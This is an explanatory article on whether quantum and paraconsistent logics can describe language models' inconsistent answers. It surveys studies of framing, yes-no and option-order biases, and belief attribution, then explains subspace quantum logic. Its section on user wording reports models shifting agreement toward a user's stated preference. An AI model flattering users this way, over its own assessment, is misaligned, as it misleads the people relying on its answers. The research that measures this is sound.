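# Can non-Boolean logics model contradictory beliefs and heuristic judgements in language models?

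## What would it mean for a language model to hold contradictory beliefs?

Classical, or Boolean, logic treats every proposition as either true or false and lets a reasoner combine any propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Non-Boolean logics give up at least one of its laws. Quantum logic goes back to a 1936 proposal by the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, they thought the success of quantum mechanics cast doubt on the distributive law, which governs how "and" combines with "or". Paraconsistent logics drop the rule that a contradiction entails every other proposition. Large language models seem a natural place to try these logics because the same model may answer a question differently when the wording or the surrounding conversation changes. Whether such a model holds contradictory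 beliefs depends on what counts as a belief and which answers one compares.

### From prompt to belief

A language model takes a text prompt and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". A program then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Mathematically, the model is a function from prompts to probability distributions over continuations. This function stays fixed between conversations, and each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. A question's context is whatever accompanies it (wording, earlier questions and answers, answer labels, an assigned role), and it can affect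 the answer only through the prompt.

Researchers infer a model's beliefs from its answers, its stated probabilities, its choices, or the numerical activity inside it, and these do not always agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet gains two points if the event occurs and loses one otherwise, so it is favourable on average if the event is more than one-third likely. Either the stated 60% is not the belief behind the choice, or something else, such as risk aversion, also shapes the choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this kind of mismatch. If a model acts on its stated probability, an observer who already knows that probability should learn nothing more about the truth from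 seeing the action. If the action does help to predict the truth, the stated probability left out information that the action reflects.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, and they set out four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. Coherence requires that the decoded attitudes follow logic or the probability axioms, extend to combinations such as "P and Q", and stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the state to produce its output, which researchers can check by altering the state and seeing whether the answers get worse.

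Each condition comes in degrees, and accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's internal activity to classify sentences as true or false. The probe had scored above 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

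Some philosophers question whether language models have beliefs at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife although the snow knows nothing. They argue that a belief succeeds or fails by whether it is true, whereas developers first train a model only to match the statistics of text. Later training that rewards truthful answers can supply the missing standard, so on their account a chatbot may have beliefs that the original model lacked. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution in applying the word "belief" to simple text-only systems, but thinks less caution is needed as developers add images and other contact with the world.

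If belief requires coherence, a model that gives conflicting answers might have no beliefs at all, rather than contradictory ones. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, considers an argument for the stronger claim that nobody can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. He traces the argument to Aristotle and rejects it. One of his replies, that believing not-p is more than failing to behave as if p, also applies to language models. A subject can therefore show positive signs of both beliefs, and refusing to ascribe both would be dogmatic. Coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense also allows for contradictory beliefs, since a system can be coherent on the whole and contradict itself in places.

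The most capable recent models do seem coherent enough on the whole to be described as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases, drawn from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. It ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. The newer result supports attributing beliefs to models, at least in the modest sense of states that an observer can infer from some of a model's outputs and use to predict the rest.

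### Four kinds of conflict

Suppose a user gives a model an engineer's report on a bridge and asks whether the bridge is safe. The model could appear to contradict itself in four different ways.

The model answers yes when the options read "yes or no", but answers no in another conversation where the report is the same and the options read "no or yes". The order of the options is not evidence about the bridge, so nothing the model has learned can justify the difference. Whether this is one mind holding contradictory beliefs depends on what has the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour the view that the individual is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation. On that view, the two answers resemble a disagreement between two people. If the believer is instead the fixed function underlying both conversations, the conflict is internal.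 Smolin and Wilder's measurements fall between these two views. They had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the replies was associated with the particular stretch of reasoning that preceded them, yet evidence gathered after one stretch usually still helped to predict behaviour after another.

A model can also contradict itself within one answer, for example by writing that a bridge opened in 1931 and, two paragraphs later, that it opened in 1936. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a logical contradiction when a final answer contains incompatible claims about the same object under the same conditions and does not resolve them. This excludes answers in which the model corrects itself midway, since it has not settled on both claims. Such contradictions are hard to detect automatically. On a measure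 that penalises both misses and false alarms, one judging model, Hy3, scored 57 out of 100 at finding contradictions in 2,500 human-labelled responses, compared with 82 at finding needless repetition.

A model's answers can also differ by chance. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, about three in ten runs of the same prompt will return "no". These answers come from one distribution, so they no more contradict each other than two coin tosses do. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removes much of this variation but not all. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding effects on the processor, which depend on what else it is computing, still shift token probabilities noticeably between 0.1 and 0.9 and far less near 0 or 1. Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's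 reasoning model R1, given the same prompt twice, reached the same correct answer by two derivations whose token counts differed by roughly 13%. An experimenter who compares a single answer from each of two conversations therefore cannot tell an effect of context from chance. Telling them apart requires many samples per prompt or the token probabilities themselves.

A model may also change its answer because it has learned something. The user adds that an inspector found a crack in a main cable, and "yes" becomes "no". Hofweber and colleagues separate the coherence of beliefs held at one time from the revision of beliefs over time, and revising a belief on good evidence is not a fault. The standard rule for revision, conditionalisation, replaces the probability of A with the probability of A given the new evidence. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model changed its answer because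 of good evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Such discussions may contain some real arguments and a lot of mere pressure.

Ordinary probability theory can model answers that conflict because of chance or learning, so these cases don't need a new logic. A non-Boolean logic is useful when answers conflict across contexts with the same relevant evidence, or when a single answer asserts a contradiction and doesn't resolve it.

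### Two questions and one distribution

Let A be the proposition that the bridge is safe and B the proposition that it has needed major repairs, and let the model answer yes or no to each. In Boolean logic, A and B generate four complete combinations: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. Every other statement about the two questions joins some of these four with "or", which makes sixteen statements in all, from the contradiction (none of the four) to the tautology (all of them). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* (2002) gives the full axioms and the result that an equation holds in every Boolean algebra exactly when it holds for the two values true and false, so a truth table is enough to check it.

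The distributive law is one of those axioms:

A and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C).

Put not-B in the place of C. Since "B or not-B" is always true, the left side is simply A, and the law becomes

A = (A and B) or (A and not-B).

If the bridge is safe, then it is safe and has needed repairs, or it is safe and has not. This hardly seems worth writing down, but quantum logic denies that it holds in general, and classical probability relies on it. A joint distribution gives a probability to each of the four combinations, with a total of 1. The marginal of A is the probability of a yes to A whatever the answer to B. Because the two ways for A to be true exclude each other,

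P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).

Now suppose that many samples from the two conversations about the bridge give the following (invented) frequencies.

| Answers | Options read "yes or no" | Options read "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| A yes, B no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A no, B yes | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| A no, B no | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Marginal: A yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Marginal: B yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |

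A single context-free joint distribution cannot account for both columns. It would consist of four fixed numbers, and P(A), the sum of two of them, would have to be 0.70 in one conversation and 0.50 in the other. *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues, 2015) states the general principle that one random variable cannot have two different distributions. Question B passes this check, with 0.60 in both columns. Even if A had passed too, the two contexts could still differ in how often A and B both receive a yes. That would also rule out a context-free distribution, because a pair of variables has only one joint distribution, as *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality* (Dzhafarov, 2021) explains with survey questions about holidays and Covid-19.

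Each column is a classical distribution, and the argument rules out only a single distribution that ignores the context. The figures also do not yet show contradictory beliefs. According to the Lockean thesis, which *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up, a proposition counts as believed when its probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the model believes that the bridge is safe in one conversation and has no belief either way in the other. The two conversations would flatly contradict each other only if the second marginal dropped below 0.4.

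Heuristic judgements can be inconsistent even within one conversation. A heuristic judgement uses a quick rule to replace a hard question with an easier one. Asked which of two foreign cities has more inhabitants, a person may pick the one with the more familiar name. This often works, but judgements based on familiarity or resemblance can violate the laws of probability. In the table, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because P(A) equals P(A and B) plus a number that cannot be negative. Yet a person judging by resemblance can find a detailed story likelier than one of its parts. A language model's answers may show the same pattern, but that alone does not establish that anything like the human shortcut produced them.

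### Three responses and a test

One response to such data is to change the logic. Quantum logic gives up the distributive law. Classical logic commits anyone who holds two contradictory beliefs to every claim, and paraconsistent logics block that inference.

Another option is to change the rule for probabilities. In quantum probability, a vector represents the state, a subspace represents the answer yes, and the probability of that answer is the squared length of the vector's projection onto the subspace. Some pairs of questions then have no joint distribution. In physics, the new probability rule comes with the new logic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quantum logic describes a long-standing view that the formalism concerns only measurement outcomes and implies nothing about logic. Someone who uses the probability rule for a language model can take the same view,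 and need not assume that the model's computation is a quantum process.

The conservative response is to keep Boolean logic and classical probability and add the context as a variable, c. P(A | c) is then 0.70 for one order of the options and 0.50 for the other. A classical model of this kind always exists, so this approach is safe, but it is uninformative without further restrictions.

With enough free parameters, both quantum and classical models can reproduce the table, but so can a list of its figures, so a good fit is weak evidence for a model. A formalism describes behaviour if it rules out answers that could have occurred and predicts new ones; otherwise it only relabels the data. For example, a theory might require A and B to receive different answers with the same frequency in both conversations. The invented figures would refute it, because the answers differ with frequency 0.50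 in one conversation and 0.60 in the other. No such figures could refute a theory with a free parameter for every cell, because it could fit any table.

Smolin and Wilder faced the same problem with their degrees of belief. They note that a single number can encode any behaviour if the functions linking belief to response are flexible enough. They therefore required that a higher degree of belief always make the corresponding action more likely. They also described the same decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. They then fitted their model on two of these descriptions and predicted responses to the third. For the most capable language models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For the less capable ones, they were significantly less accurate than when the model was fitted on all three.

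## How inconsistent are language models' answers today?

In the invented bridge example, reversing the options lowered the probability of a "yes" from 0.70 to 0.50. Measured shifts in recent models range from almost zero to about 90 percentage points. The size of the shift depends on the model, what the experimenter changes, and whether the model gave the answers nearly equal probabilities before the change.

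### Approving, opposing and the word "no"

Someone who approves of an action should not also oppose it, so a "yes" to "Do you approve?" should go with a "no" to "Do you oppose?". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models often fail this test. Its first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and its second had 490 participants. In the second study's moral dilemmas, every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on the phrasing even when the physical action stayed the same. People showed no such tendency. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, although a respondent can prefer inaction without being inconsistent. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports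 that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas.

Language models also lean towards "no" on questions that aren't about morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, recast classification questions with two neutral options, A and B, as yes-no questions. In English, the number of answers equivalent to B rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement.

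A "no" can win because the model rejects the proposal, because it favours the word, or because "no" was the last option it read. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations in 1.35 million one-question conversations. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each dilemma sets a harmful act with good overall consequences against a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model favours the harmful act when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it favours the same act when "no" endorses it. A consistent model gives the same figure both times. The difference

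b = p₊ − p₋

is −1 for a model that always says "no" to both questions and +1 for one that always says "yes" to both. Huang measured b with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. The average of the two values gives the pull of the word, and half their difference gives the pull of the position.

With reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it said "no" almost regardless of the question. Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for the second option accounted for −0.21. Some of the planned answers could not be decoded, so the sign of b is more certain than its exact size.

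OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked consistent on the same test, with a b of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Luna showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, so it tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. The pull reappeared with other pairs of symbols. In the yes-no version, the affirmative verdict is always the word "yes", so a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no" can cancel out. A small difference between two wordings is therefore poor evidence that context has no effect.

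### Close calls and settled questions

Huang also measured each model's view by asking it to rate the two courses of action on numerical scales instead of answering yes or no. The difference between the ratings, θ, runs from −1 to +1. Across 24 logically equivalent versions of the rating task, θ typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21, much less than the largest yes-no effects, so the models had fairly stable views that the yes-no format distorted.

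The distortion was greatest where θ was near zero. Huang described it with the equations

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter m measures how far the wording shifts the model's tipping point, and s measures how gradually the answer changes around that point. Take invented values of −0.3 for m and 0.1 for s. When θ is 0, p₊ is about 0.05 and p₋ about 0.95, an almost complete reversal. When θ is 0.8, both probabilities exceed 0.99 and the reversal disappears, although the model is exactly as susceptible to wording as before.

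The second case is an example of saturation, in which nearly all the probability falls on one answer, making consistency hard to measure. Wording had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas used for every model were close calls for it, so it seems robust. Wording also had little overall effect on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and according to the fitted equations, the small total came from opposing pulls towards the word "no" and towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched answers so sharply that the data were not enough to determine how susceptible it was.

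### The position of an option

Surveys offer more than two answers, which makes it easier to separate the effect of an answer's position from the meaning of "yes" and "no". In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) took 62 questions from the World Values Survey and changed them in ten ways, including reversed options, typing errors, synonyms and full paraphrases. They put every version to nine models 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to 2,027%.

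Larger models were more consistent when the options were reversed. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on 50%, and the smallest Llama, with one billion parameters, on none. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the smaller models also varied more when they received an identical prompt again. A model that answers partly at random will rarely produce the same counts in two sets of 25 runs, even if the change of prompt has no effect on it. The preference for the last option is better evidence that order affects answers, because chance alone would not lead all nine models to favour the same position.

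*QSTN* (2025), a paper on survey software from the same research group, reports that, in the earlier results, paraphrases and reversed options disturbed the answers more than swapping letters within a word or removing the "don't know" option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral judgements also changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

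The favoured position varies with the model and the question format. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 earlier models on questions from a United States census survey and found a preference for answers labelled "A". In Huang's yes-no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the first option, and the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. Changing the labels could reverse a model's preference.

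### One belief and three ways to ask for a decision

A reworded prompt can also present the same decision in different terms, such as the thresholds, error weights and bets that Smolin and Wilder used. In the first of three matched prompts, they told the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected outcome should use the same 20% threshold in all three. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth accepting when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

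Let z, a number between 0 and 1, be the hidden degree of belief that they inferred for each case. For each decision prompt, they fitted the equation

logit P(act) = α + β logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and α and β (which must be positive) belong to the prompt. The model is as likely to act as not when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when logit(z) equals −α/β. That value of z is the model's effective threshold, and one can compare it with the threshold in the instructions. To fix the scale of z, the researchers assumed that the probabilities a model states are equal to z on average.

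Suppose a model's belief is 25%, and its effective threshold is 20% when the prompt states a threshold but 30% when the prompt offers a bet. It will screen the patient but decline the equivalent bet. The two decisions conflict, but both follow from the same belief. The same mechanism could explain the earlier hypothetical model that puts an event at 60% and refuses a bet at 2:1, if its effective threshold for bets is above 60%.

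Smolin and Wilder found this kind of mismatch in the weaker models and illustrated it with Google's small Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The less capable the model, the more its effective thresholds differed from the instructions and from one another, and the threshold was often higher for a bet. The strongest models showed largely no framing effects. Even the weaker models' decisions varied systematically with one hidden belief, which they seemed to convert into action using a different numerical scale for each framing.

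The strongest models also came close to reporting their beliefs accurately. A single probability stated by one of these models gave over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all its other answers combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model. On these tasks, a classical account with one belief and several thresholds therefore explains a good deal of apparent contradiction. But the tasks favour consistency, because every prompt asked the model to reason before it answered.

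### What the user has already said

A prompt can reveal which answer the user hopes to hear. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The neutral prompt was "Is Luna the better choice?", and other prompts were statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?". The model had to reply "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in separate conversations so that a model's own preference between them cancelled out. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers.

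| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna is the better choice; only Luna named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Luna is the better choice; both names given | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| I should go with Luna | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Luna and Willow cannot both be the better choice, so if "yes" means "better", a coherent respondent's average over the two options cannot exceed 50%. With "maybe?", the models averaged 68% and 59%. One charitable explanation is that they took "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" to mean only that Luna might be better, which could be true of both options. "I should go with Luna" is harder to read that way, and the gap between "right?" and "maybe?" was still 21 points with that wording. A low percentage is harder to interpret, because Parikh's method cannot distinguish disagreement from a refusal to choose.

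Some models seem to respond to the form of a request as well as to the preference it reveals. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The models could be treating the user's preference as evidence, which would be reasonable in matters of taste. But "right?" reveals much the same preference, and it made 35 models significantly less likely to agree than the neutral question did.

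Longer conversations can have larger effects, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* isolates a simpler kind of pressure, the repetition of one assertion. Its theory, which the researchers tested on several models and tasks, implies that a model's internal state settles as the repetitions continue. Some answers therefore never change, however often the assertion appears, while others are bound to change. The levelling off is not a fault, since a careful person would also give little weight to the tenth repetition of a claim. It is more troubling if repetition alone changes an answer.

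### Contradiction inside one sentence

All these conflicts arise between separate prompts. Models may do better when both halves of a contradiction appear in the same prompt. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true and the sentence is therefore not a logical contradiction. It is odd because asserting that it is raining normally implies that the speaker believes it.

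Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, turned each of 200 propositions into a Moorean sentence ("p, but I don't believe that"), an outright contradiction ("p, but it isn't") and a harmless sentence ("p, but that's okay"). Twelve models then judged whether a speaker made sense in saying them. Eleven were models with downloadable weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most, the Moorean sentences less and the contradictions least, which is the same order in which people rank them. Only Haiku with reasoning switched on departed from this order.

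Paraphrasing the Moorean sentences did not make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording. The researchers then kept the sentences the same but changed the situation. For example, it is not odd for Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that". This change raised acceptance of the Moorean sentences by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, but changed acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 and 15 points.

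This is good evidence that models can recognise a contradiction in someone else's speech and use context sensibly when they judge it, but not that their own commitments are consistent. Zheng and colleagues also asked each model which sentences Robin could say in a given state of mind, and separately which states of mind she could be in if she said a given sentence, and the answers did not match. When Robin's evidence supported p but she believed the opposite, the models answered that she could assert only not-p. Yet when given the Moorean sentence, they accepted that she might be in that state of mind. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled a rule about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

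### Are newer models more consistent?

Smolin and Wilder's results clearly suggest consistency, and the survey results of Rupprecht and colleagues suggest the same for larger models, but other 2026 results do not. Huang found at least one measurable bias in each of 23 configurations, and bias did not consistently rise or fall with release date or model size. Luna, one of the newer models, had the strongest bias towards affirmation.

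In Parikh's data, the effect of "right?" changed direction over successive model generations. With only one option named, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Developers may have trained newer models not to flatter users, but a model that overcorrects is still inconsistent. The trend depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", "right?" lowered agreement in nearly every model, and release order did not predict by how much. Both old and new models showed the gap between "right?" and "maybe?". In four open training pipelines, Parikh found no such gap in models that had only learned to predict text. It appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants.

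Size alone does not guarantee logical consistency either. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that had not had this later training. A model should accept a word such as "dog" after exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". The models did better than chance on only 16 to 23% of these examples, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. On implications, such as from "is a dog" to "is a mammal", the success rate of the Gemma 3 models fell from about 80% for the smallest to 45% for the largest. The researchers adjusted the token probabilities to estimate which continuations a model treats as acceptable. The figures still call for some caution, because a model may prefer "dog" to "mammal" because writers do, even if it treats dogs as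 mammals.

These studies probably disagree in large part because they asked for answers in different ways. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before answering factual questions. Parikh required one-word answers about matters of taste, and Huang found the largest effects when models answered moral dilemmas without reasoning. When Huang switched reasoning on, the overall yes-no bias moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. At maximum reasoning, every component of Opus 5's bias was small. Luna improved less, with its bias towards affirmation falling from 0.42 to 0.22.

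Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of the replies, and the replies agreed well with the earlier numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Saturation can't fully explain the improvement that Smolin and Wilder found, because they estimated each model's tipping point as well as how often its answers changed. The evidence therefore supports a trend towards consistency in reasoned decisions, but shows no general trend in forced one-word answers to close questions.

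### What a theory of these answers must reproduce

A theory has to predict the direction of each effect, because the claim that context matters is equally compatible with Sonnet 4.5 answering "no" to both questions and with Luna answering "yes" to both. No single direction fits every model, so a theory may need separate parameters for each.

For a given model, wording matters most when the two answers are almost equally likely, and very little when one is much more likely than the other. Any theory in which a change of wording always shifts the probability of an answer by the same number of percentage points is therefore wrong. Huang's equations reproduce this pattern with two parameters and ordinary probabilities, so more elaborate formalisms should be compared against them.

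Framing effects are smaller in stronger models, and some yes-no effects shrink when the same model reasons for longer, even though the question hasn't changed. A theory that attributes the conflict to a fixed relation between two questions would have to explain why that relation depends on which model answers and how long it reasons.

Nearly all the effects in these experiments are changes in marginals. Contextuality researchers call such changes direct influences, and a classical model can represent them by including the context as a variable. The more distinctive predictions of quantum probability, such as the QQ equality, concern the joint distribution of answers to two questions. Testing them requires asking a language model both questions in both orders.

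## Does quantum logic allow a contradiction to be believed?

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" so strongly that it gave opposite verdicts on the same act. A logic of contradictory beliefs would have to describe a model that accepts both A and not-A. Standard quantum logic rules out contradictions as firmly as Boolean logic does, even though it was built for questions that resist a single classical description. It differs from Boolean logic in giving up the distributive law, which lets it represent two questions that cannot both have settled answers at the same time.

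### Propositions as subspaces

In classical physics, a proposition corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" correspond to the intersection, union and complement of these sets. In *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936) replaced these sets with subspaces. The subspaces of a plane are the origin alone (the zero subspace), every line through the origin, and the whole plane. A state is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and a proposition is certain in that state if the arrow lies in its subspace.

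"A and B" is the intersection of the two subspaces. "Not A" is the orthogonal complement, which contains every arrow at right angles to all of A, so the negation of a line in the plane is the perpendicular line. "A or B" is the span, the smallest subspace that contains both. Two different lines span the whole plane, because every arrow in the plane is the sum of an arrow along one line and an arrow along the other.

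Quantum logic represents "A or B" by the span of the two lines rather than their union, because a union of subspaces need not be a subspace, as Fernández Cuesta, Piazzai and Rivieccio explain in *Quantum Logics in Cognition*. The span also contains arrows between the lines, so "A or B" can be certain when neither A nor B is.

A implies B when A lies inside B. For Birkhoff and von Neumann, this means that the probability of A never exceeds that of B. The zero subspace contains no arrow of length 1, so it is true in no state and stands for the absurd proposition.

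### Two lines 30 degrees apart

Let A ("the bridge is safe") be the horizontal line and B ("it has needed major repairs") a line 30 degrees above it. Not-B is then the line at 120 degrees. B and not-B together span the plane, and the intersection of A with the plane is A:

A and (B or not-B) = A.

But A meets B only at the origin, and it meets not-B only at the origin:

(A and B) or (A and not-B) = 0 or 0 = 0.

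The distributive law requires these two results to be equal, but one is a line and the other is a point. The law fails in the same way for any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The size of the angle matters only once we assign probabilities to the lines.

In Birkhoff and von Neumann's physical example, A is the statement that a particle's wave is on the left of a dividing plane, not-A that it is on the right, and B that it is symmetric about the plane. "B and (A or not-A)" is equivalent to B, but "B and A" and "B and not-A" are both impossible.

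In the bridge example, "safe" and "repaired" are each possible, but all four combinations of answers are absurd. The Boolean rule that A implies B whenever "A and not-B" is absurd also fails here, because "A and not-B" is absurd but A does not imply B. Birkhoff and von Neumann noted that, given their other axioms, this rule is equivalent to the distributive law.

They left open what "and" means experimentally for two propositions in general. This is a practical difficulty for a language model, because a user can ask in one prompt whether the bridge is safe and has needed repairs, and the model may sensibly say yes. It would then have accepted a proposition that is absurd in this geometry. Anyone who represents A and B by these lines therefore needs another account of the combined question.

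### Why contradictions stay absurd

The line perpendicular to A meets A only at the origin, so

A and not-A = 0.

This holds for every subspace in any number of dimensions, because no arrow of non-zero length is at right angles to itself. The zero subspace lies inside every other subspace, so a contradiction implies every proposition, as it does in Boolean logic. Birkhoff and von Neumann remarked that logicians had usually doubted the laws of negation, whereas mechanics pointed to the distributive law as the "weakest link".

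Later quantum logic differs from Birkhoff and von Neumann's in other respects. *The birth of quantum logic* (Rédei, 2007) uses von Neumann's letters to explain why the two men rejected the infinite-dimensional version based on the spaces of quantum mechanics. Their objection does not affect the plane, which has only two dimensions. Fernández Cuesta and colleagues propose the modern standard version as a model of human reasoning. It also defines negation as the orthogonal complement, so their proposal could accommodate failures of the distributive law, but not belief in a contradiction.

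The plane can represent indecision. When the state lies along B, B is certain, but neither A nor not-A is. Philosophers disagree about whether such in-between states, called superpositions, contain contradictions. Ghose and Patra (2025) summarise the dispute in *Context and Complementarity*. Da Costa and de Ronde accept the contradictions as real and use paraconsistent logic to stop them from implying every statement. Becker Arenhart and Krause reply that the supposedly contradictory properties are only contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The geometry favours the second view, since a state along B lies in neither A nor not-A.

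Suppose a language model affirms A in one conversation and denies it in another. One quantum description puts the model in the same in-between state both times and treats each answer as a chance outcome. Both prompts, if repeated, should then produce the same mixture of answers. That does not fit Sonnet 4.5, whose verdict reversed with the wording. Alternatively, the two prompts may put the model in different states, one in A and one in not-A. Each state is consistent, and Boolean logic can describe the change equally well.

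### Classical blocks and how they join

Quantum logic contains many pieces of Boolean logic. In the plane, the zero subspace, A, not-A and the whole plane form one Boolean algebra, and B and not-B belong to another. The distributive law holds within each piece and can fail only when a formula mixes them. In *New forms of quantum value indefiniteness*, Svozil (2018) describes such pieces as the largest classical parts of a quantum logic. Physicists call them contexts, but their other name, "blocks", avoids confusion with the context of a prompt.

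In three dimensions, three perpendicular lines generate a block. Rotating two of them about the third gives a new block that shares the third line with the old one. In two dimensions, different blocks share only the zero subspace and the whole plane.

Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that, from three dimensions upwards, propositions cannot all have fixed truth values that the blocks reveal. No labelling of lines as true or false makes exactly one line true in every set of perpendicular lines that generates a block while giving each line the same label in all its blocks. Such a labelling is possible in the plane, where no line belongs to two perpendicular pairs, so one line in each pair can be labelled true and the other false.

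A later version of the proof, in four dimensions, uses a counting argument. It arranges 18 lines in nine blocks of four, with each line in exactly two blocks. If each block had exactly one true line, counting the true lines block by block would give nine. But this count includes every true line twice, so it must be even, and no such assignment is possible.

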